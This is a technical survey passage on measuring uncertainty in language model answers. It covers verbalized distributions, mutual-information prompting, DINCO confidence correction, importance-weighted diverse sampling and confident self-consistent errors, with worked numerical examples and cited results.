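The answers a model gives when asked for alternatives are a poor guide to the answers it produces when sampled. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sample from a 70:30 distribution, it picked A every time, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right figures. The stated distribution has an entropy of 0.61 nats, and the sampled one has zero. Describing the distribution was easy because the prompt had already given the numbers.

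In a harder test, GPT-4o had to predict how respondents had answered 100 questions from US opinion surveys. The distributions it stated had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the survey results, meaning that on average 22% of the probability would have to move to other answers to match the survey. The usual alternative, which is to have the model answer as 100 imaginary respondents and count the answers, did worse, with a distance of 0.46.

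For one question, about US states, Zhang and colleagues averaged ten distributions of probabilities stated by Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared the average with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was small, at 0.12. But the frequency of a state's name in text does not measure uncertainty, and averaging ten replies hides how much individual replies might vary.

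The probabilities that models state for their answers are far higher than their chances of being right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested an older prompt that also asks for several guesses and their probabilities. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. It was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stated probabilities also ranked right answers above wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.57 for detecting errors.

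These commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues found that, on creative writing, Verbalized Sampling increased variety 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Greater variety would not by itself make the stated probabilities more accurate.

### Suggesting an answer and measuring the effect

Iterative prompting measures how much the prompt influences the model's answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed it in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), and Park and Cho tested a version that uses pairs of answers. The model first receives the question in the usual way, then receives it again with an added sentence that presents its first answer as one answer to the question.

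The aim is to separate questions with several right answers from questions where the model is guessing. If the model has learned how common each right answer is, seeing one of them should not affect its next answer. If it is guessing, the suggested answer is new information, and its next answer will tend to follow the suggestion.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) demonstrated this with a small model trained on artificial questions, some with fixed answers that the model could learn and others with random answers. Putting an answer in the prompt, whether correct or not, raised the probability of that answer on the questions with fixed answers but had no effect on those with random answers.

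Mutual information measures how strongly the second answer depends on the first. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the first answer falls in cluster a and the second in cluster b, and let p₁(a) and p₂(b) be the separate probabilities of the two answers. Then

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p₁(a) p₂(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of clusters. It is zero when the second answer doesn't depend on the first.

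Take the question about what the drug sotorasib targets. Suppose the model first answers KRAS G12C or KRAS G12D with equal probability, and then repeats the suggested answer 90% of the time:

| First answer | Second answer G12C | Second answer G12D |
|---|---|---|
| G12C | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| G12D | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each answer has a probability of 0.5 in both positions, so independence would give 0.25 in every cell. The mutual information is

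I = 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

For the Hubble question, suppose the model names one of two valid methods with equal probability and ignores the suggestion. All four cells are then 0.25, so I is zero. But semantic entropy is 0.69 nats for both questions.

### The assumption behind the lower bound

The method assumes that successive answers would be independent under the true distribution of answers, r. The true probability of a pair is then r(a) × r(b). The divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs splits into three parts:

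KL(model's pairs ‖ true pairs) = I + KL(p₁ ‖ r) + KL(p₂ ‖ r).

None of these terms can be negative, so the model is at least I away from the truth, whatever the truth is. The literature therefore calls mutual information a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. If the assumption holds, a high value is evidence that the model lacks knowledge, but a low value doesn't show that the model knows the answer. For example, a model that always answers Sydney has a mutual information of zero. More generally, I cannot exceed the semantic entropy of the first answers, so the method detects no epistemic uncertainty when a post-trained model always gives the same first answer.

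The independence assumption is doubtful because a well-informed person, told in the second prompt that one way to measure the Hubble constant uses supernovae, might deliberately name a different one. If the model switches to the other method 90% of the time, the 0.45 and 0.05 entries in the table swap places. Mutual information is still 0.37 nats, so it is the same whether the model is helpfully adding a second right answer or copying a guess.

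A suggestion can also change answers the model would otherwise get right. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) drew 15 answers per question with no added context, with correct context and with misleading context. Misleading context led models to wrong answers on some questions they had answered correctly without context, while their measured uncertainty stayed low. A shift toward the suggestion therefore doesn't prove the model lacked the knowledge.

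Small samples can also inflate the estimate of I. Suppose a question has so many valid answers that eight pairs contain eight different first answers and eight different second answers. Each observed pair then has an estimated probability of 1/8, while independence would predict 1/64. The estimate of I is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, even if the suggestion had no effect.

Park and Cho used eight pairs per question. They could compute importance weights for their steered pairs because the target was the model's distribution under the same two prompts, so the weights had to correct only for the steering. The table gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation across subsamples of questions.

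| Question set | Llama 3, ordinary | Llama 3, SDLG | Llama 3, steered | LLaDA, ordinary | LLaDA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| AmbigQA | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.63 ± 0.08 | 0.63 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |

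Many of these scores are barely better than chance, and the differences between samplers are about as large as the standard deviations. Semantic entropy from ordinary samples reached 0.68 to 0.88 with Llama 3 on the same four sets, though with 16 answers and a stricter standard for correctness. Mutual information scored no higher than 0.56 on AmbigQA, even though it should suit that set, where questions often have several valid answers.

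Park and Cho suspect that errors in grouping the answers added noise. They also describe their version as an illustration rather than a faithful reproduction of the original method, which grouped answers by word overlap. The results are therefore weaker evidence against the idea itself than against measuring mutual information with so few pairs.

### Correcting for suggestibility

Suggestibility also affects the simpler approach of asking the model how confident it is in an answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the term for a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim because the claim is in the prompt. In their hypothetical example, a model with no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

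Their correction, DINCO, uses such contradictions to detect inflated confidence:

1. The model answers the question, and the software collects alternative answers ("distractors") by beam search. If only text is available, it asks the model for a list.
2. The software asks about each answer in a separate prompt and records the model's confidence that it is correct.
3. An entailment model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.
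4. The software adds up the original answer's confidence and the weighted confidences of the alternatives. If the total is above 1, it divides the original answer's confidence by it.
5. It averages the result with the share of newly sampled answers that agree with the original answer.

If the confidences are 0.6 for 1980, 0.6 for 1990 and 0.3 for 1985, dividing by their total of 1.5 lowers the confidence in 1980 from 0.6 to 0.4. If one of five new samples gives 1980, the final figure is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3.

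The model must be asked about each answer in a separate prompt, because when it assigns probabilities to several answers in one reply, as in Verbalized Sampling, it can use arithmetic to make them add up to 1, which hides the contradiction. The correction also assumes that suggestibility inflates the confidence in all the competing answers by about the same factor. In support of the general idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence over ten possible answers was higher, on average, for questions it got wrong.

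On the same questions, dividing by the total raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853 and lowered calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171. Including the agreement among samples improved them to 0.879 and 0.097. Agreement alone did not reach that level even with 100 samples, which took 7.6 times the computation.

The results on SimpleQA show how much depends on access to token probabilities:

| Method | GPT-4.1 calibration error | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash calibration error | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
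|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Probability of generating the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| DINCO, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

When only the model's text was available, DINCO gave more realistic confidence levels than agreement among samples, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results suggest that someone who has only text and wants to flag errors would do better to ask the original question repeatedly than to collect alternative answers and ask the model about each.

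## How diverse samples can exaggerate uncertainty

A diverse sampler can return answers that the model would almost never give. Giving these answers the same weight as any other makes the model look more uncertain than its probabilities over meanings imply. Unreliable weights and mistakes in grouping answers by meaning can have the same effect. The usual tests of uncertainty measures rarely detect this over-estimation.

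### Sixteen answers about the Hubble constant

Park and Cho print sixteen answers from Llama 3 8B-Instruct to the request "Name one way to measure the Hubble constant", eight from ordinary sampling and eight from their steered sampling. They also label the clusters and say which answers are nonsensical.

| Meaning | Ordinary answers | Steered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Type Ia supernovae (exploding stars of known brightness) | 6 | 2 |
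| Cepheids (pulsating stars of known brightness) | 2 | 1 |
| Cosmic microwave background (radiation from the early universe) | 0 | 1 |
| Nonsense, in four clusters of one answer each | 0 | 4 |

Steering produced one valid method that was missing from the ordinary sample, the cosmic microwave background. It also produced "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha" and three fragments, such as "The expansion". There may have been so many fragments because an answer that stops early is unlikely to agree with an earlier one.

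If every answer counts equally, the ordinary sample has an entropy of

H = −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56 nats.

The steered sample has one cluster with two of the eight answers and six clusters with one each, so

H = 0.25 ln 4 + 6 × 0.125 ln 8 = 0.35 + 1.56 ≈ 1.91 nats.

This is close to the maximum of 2.08 nats for eight answers. Deleting the nonsense answers leaves four answers with an entropy of 1.04 nats, so they account for about two thirds of the increase.

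The rest of the increase may be partly real. A method with a probability of 5% is missing from eight ordinary draws about two thirds of the time, so the estimate of 0.56 nats is probably a little low. But the steered proportions clearly differ from those in the model's ordinary answers. If half of Llama 3's ordinary answers were nonsense, there would be only a 0.4% chance of finding none in eight draws.

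The same thing happened with LLaDA, the model that fills in masked words. Its eight ordinary answers all described the same method, which gives an entropy of zero. Of its eight steered answers, three described that method, one named the cosmic microwave background, and four were vague or nonsensical. If each answer counts equally, the entropy of the steered answers is 1.67 nats, or 0.56 nats without the four vague or nonsensical ones.

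### Counting rare answers as common ones

These figures come from simple counting, whereas Park and Cho weight their answers before computing entropy. They give no weights for this example, but they point out that researchers commonly use methods that promote diversity without correcting for the bias.

Suppose Llama 3 writes nonsense 5% of the time and steering raises this to 50%. Importance weighting would then give the average nonsensical answer a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 and the average sensible answer a weight of 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. With these weights, the four nonsensical answers would have a combined share of 5%, and the entropy would fall from 1.91 to 1.26 nats. This is still 0.22 nats above the entropy without nonsense, as it should be, because a model that writes nonsense 5% of the time does have a wider spread of answers.

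Deleting the nonsense by hand is simpler, but it leaves the sensible answers in the proportions the sampler produced. Someone also has to decide what counts as nonsense, which is harder for a confident false claim than for a fragment. If a service returns only text, deletion may still be the only correction available.

### When the weights mislead

Weighting can make the uncertainty estimate too high if the sampler seldom returns the model's most likely answer. For example, under the earlier prompt that asks for an answer other than Canberra, the probabilities of Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra are 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. Under the original question, they are 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, so the true entropy is 0.39 nats. In 90% of runs of ten draws from the earlier prompt, Canberra never appears. The table compares a typical run with one that includes Canberra.

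| Ten draws | Weighted entropy (nats) | Effective sample size | Average weight before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Sydney, 2 Melbourne | 0.56 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| 7 Sydney, 2 Melbourne, 1 Canberra | 0.06 | 1.0 | 9.1 |

In the typical run, normalising gives Sydney and Melbourne a combined share of 100%, although they hold only 10% of the model's probability. The effective sample size does not reveal this error, because the ten weights are almost equal. In the rare run, the estimate is far too low.

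The average weight before normalising is a better check on the typical run. Its expected value is 1, because each answer is drawn with probability q and given weight p/q, and the sum of q × p/q over all answers is the total of p, which is 1. An average of 0.10 suggests that the sample represents only about a tenth of the model's probability. For a beam search list, the total probability of the listed answers provides a similar check, though neither check can identify the missing answers.

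Mixing in ordinary answers prevents the problem. If five of the ten answers come from the original question and five from the new prompt, each answer's weight is

w = p / (½p + ½q),

which can never exceed 2. A sample of five Canberras, four Sydneys and one Melbourne then has a weighted entropy of 0.33 nats. The cost is that only half of the draws search for alternatives, and every answer needs its probability under both distributions. For steered sampling, this would mean running the entailment model on the ordinary answers token by token as well.

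### Splitting one meaning in two

Even perfect weights can't correct a grouping error. If the entailment model splits a cluster of probability p in half, the entropy rises by p ln 2. Splitting the Canberra cluster, which has probability 0.90, would raise the entropy of the Australian example from 0.39 to 1.01 nats.

In the Hubble example, the right grouping is debatable. The main text of Park and Cho's paper describes Cepheids and supernovae as parts of one method, the distance ladder, but the appendix puts them in separate clusters. Merging them lowers the ordinary sample's entropy from 0.56 to zero and the steered sample's from 1.91 to 1.67 nats. The four nonsensical answers could also form one cluster, since none of them answers the question, and that change alone would lower the steered sample's entropy to 1.21 nats. Park and Cho similarly note that "I'm not an astronomer" and "You should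 consult a cosmology textbook" differ in meaning, but both admit ignorance when given as replies to this question.

Steering probably makes grouping errors more common, because it favours rewordings that the entailment model wrongly scores as different from earlier answers. Kuhn and colleagues measured an accuracy of over 90% on ordinary answers, but that figure may therefore not apply to steered ones. A separate model for grouping would be less likely to repeat the steering model's mistakes.

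Park and Cho suggest averaging the entropy over the possible groupings. If the entailment model gives a 50% chance that two halves of the Canberra cluster mean the same thing, the averaged entropy is 0.70 nats, halfway between 0.39 and 1.01. This reduces the error from doubtful cases, but it doesn't help when the entailment model gives a wrong judgment a high probability.

### Several right answers

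When a question has several right answers, as the Hubble question does, someone can mistake even an accurate measurement of uncertainty for a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Park and Cho suggest narrowing the question, for instance by asking for a way to measure the constant using quasars. But the user then has to know in advance that the question has several answers and which kind they want.

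Ideally, one would compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread that the question calls for, as Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Generation space size*. Generation space size is the number of different meanings that a model considers for a prompt. Yu and colleagues argue that models vary too much on factual tasks, where they invent wrong answers, and too little on creative ones, where their stories and poems resemble one another. Both observations come from earlier research rather than from the paper's own measurements. If they are right, an unweighted diverse sample would bring a model closer to the desired spread on a request for a poem and further from it on a factual question.

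The number of different meanings a model's answers should have is rarely known, so one test uses 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt clearly allows more answers than the other. For example, "Name a land animal" allows more answers than "What is the fastest land animal?" A measure is right about a pair if it is higher for the broader prompt. With ten answers per prompt from each of five models, semantic entropy was right for only 48% to 58% of pairs, depending on the model. A score based on how widely the answers spread in a separate model's embeddings was right for 59% to 75%.

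Ties count as failures in this test, which may penalise semantic entropy when each prompt's answers all fall into one cluster. Even so, the result gives little reason to use semantic entropy to estimate how many right answers a prompt has.

The comparison between models is harder to interpret. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored higher than the one with 8 billion on seven of the eight measures. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues take such results as evidence that larger models don't necessarily match the desired spread better. But they choose the best measure by assuming that the models' spread is roughly right, and then use that measure to judge the models, so a low score could result from a problem with either the measure or the model.

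### Why the usual scores miss over-estimation

Most of the experiments on diverse sampling report AUROC or PRR, which depend only on the order of the uncertainty scores. The table shows the four questions used earlier to explain these measures, with their entropies changed in three ways. PRR again stops after three rejections.

| Question | Model's answer | Original entropy | All raised by 1 nat | Only A raised | Only B raised |
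|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| B | wrong | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| C | right | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| D | wrong | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **PRR** | | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.29 | 1.00 |

Raising every entropy equally changes neither measure, but raising only the entropy of A, a question that the model answers correctly and with certainty, lowers both. AUROC can detect this kind of harm, which may explain some of the losses at high temperatures. But raising only the entropy of B makes both measures perfect, even though the estimate is then nearly three times the model's true uncertainty about B. A diverse sampler can therefore improve error detection by overestimating uncertainty, as long as it does so more on questions that the model gets wrong.

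Park and Cho also report that their uncertainty scores had a stronger Spearman correlation with answer quality than those from SDLG or diverse beam search. Spearman correlation also uses only ranks, so it doesn't change if the scores are inflated but stay in the same order.

Overestimation matters most when someone uses the entropy value itself. A system that declines to answer when entropy exceeds 0.5 nats would answer question A with the original entropy but decline it with the raised one. Choosing the threshold from scores produced by the same sampler solves this problem if the sampler inflates every score alike, but not if it raises the scores of some right answers above those of wrong ones.

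### Tests that would detect it

The most direct test is to compare a diverse sample's entropy with that of a very large ordinary sample, such as the 100 answers per question that McCabe and colleagues used. The difference should be reported with its sign, because a squared error doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low. If the same entailment model groups both samples, the comparison won't reveal splitting that affects both equally. Detecting that requires people to group at least some of the answers by hand.

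Calibration is another possible test. A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.7, for example, are right 70% of the time. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, convert semantic entropy into a confidence with the formula

confidence = e^(−H).

An entropy of zero becomes a confidence of 1, and N equally likely meanings give a confidence of 1/N. The Hubble entropies of 0.56 and 1.91 nats become confidences of 0.57 and 0.15.

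Tests of three model families on four question sets, using ordinary samples, showed that ranking and calibration can move in opposite directions. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, a Llama model's average AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.767, but its expected calibration error worsened from 0.173 to 0.186. The Mistral model showed the same pattern with smaller changes. For Qwen, AUROC fell slightly and calibration error improved slightly.

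Calibration is a less direct test of over-estimation, because it compares the score with correctness instead of with the model's probabilities. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. A sampler that exaggerates the entropy until the confidence falls to 60% would look perfectly calibrated. The formula that converts entropy to confidence, e^(−H), also affects the result, because it can't exceed the probability of the largest cluster and is usually lower. In the Australian example, the true entropy gives a confidence of only 0.68, although Canberra has a probability of 0.90.

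### Wrong answers that the model nearly always gives

Correcting a diverse sample removes the exaggeration, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes almost every time. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital with probability 0.99 and Canberra with probability 0.01, the correctly weighted entropy is only 0.06 nats.

Leaving out the weights would raise the entropy of a sample with one answer of each kind to 0.69 nats, but it would do so even when the model gives the right answer with probability 0.99.

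Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if fifteen sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. On trivia and science questions, they tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for the self-consistent ones. If an error has zero entropy, a right answer can at best tie with it, because entropy can't be lower than zero.

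They also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of the other kind. If this pattern continues, methods that rely on disagreement between samples will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

Corrected sampling may still detect some of these errors. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare answers even rarer. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at temperature 1, the second falls to about 0.003 at temperature 0.5, and fifteen draws miss it 96% of the time. A diverse sampler could find this answer and give the correct entropy at temperature 1, but that is only 0.20 nats, a weak warning of an error.

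Confident errors can be very common on difficult multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs from a graduate computer science course in which participants drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, or about 37% of all the results.

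These figures overstate how often the model is nearly certain of a wrong meaning, since even an 80:20 split has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Ding also found that the order of the options influenced the answers. Shuffling them on 48 questions lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini, so some of the agreement came from a preference for certain letters. The samples did show GPT-4.1's uncertainty on competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Its most common answer made up only 46% of its samples on average, but was right just 17% of the time.

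Newer models in the same study were also often wrong when their samples agreed. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding calls this part of the study exploratory because it used ten samples per question and had no control over the temperature.

Questions about common misconceptions are also difficult, because the model may have learned the misconception. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), average semantic entropy on TruthfulQA was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for ordinary sampling in Park and Cho's tests. The TruthfulQA test used five answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a cut-off that removed the least likely tokens, and these settings probably hid some of the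 uncertainty.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, which allowed a comparison of both modes with the same weights. The paper measures the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of four wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5.

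Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Because the two modes make errors on different problems, Althoubi repeated the comparisons using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Reasoning still raised the probability in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

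But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model may therefore make fewer confident errors in total, even if a larger share of its errors repeat the same answer.

Since sampling one model on one prompt can't expose such an error, several researchers have tried changing the prompt or the model. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes answer one wording of a question incorrectly with high certainty, although they consistently answer it correctly when asked directly. Park and Cho propose sampling answers to several paraphrases of the question, which could reveal some of these cases. The result would then measure uncertainty across wordings as well as answers.

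A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They trained a small classifier to detect errors from the answering model's internal activations. Adding a second classifier that used another model's activations on the same answer raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

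On GPQA, however, Ding found much more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. Multiple choice makes matches more likely because there are only three wrong options, but the overlap was clearly above chance for two of the three Claude models. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than if their errors were independent.

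Yu, Niu and colleagues instead trained the model to repeat right answers and vary wrong ones. The model wrote eight answers to each training question. A right answer got an extra reward for agreeing with the others, and a wrong answer got one for disagreeing. This raised the Llama model's average AUROC across the four question sets to 0.834 and lowered its average calibration error to 0.108. Accuracy averaged 43%, compared with 45% after training only for right answers and 42% before either kind of training.
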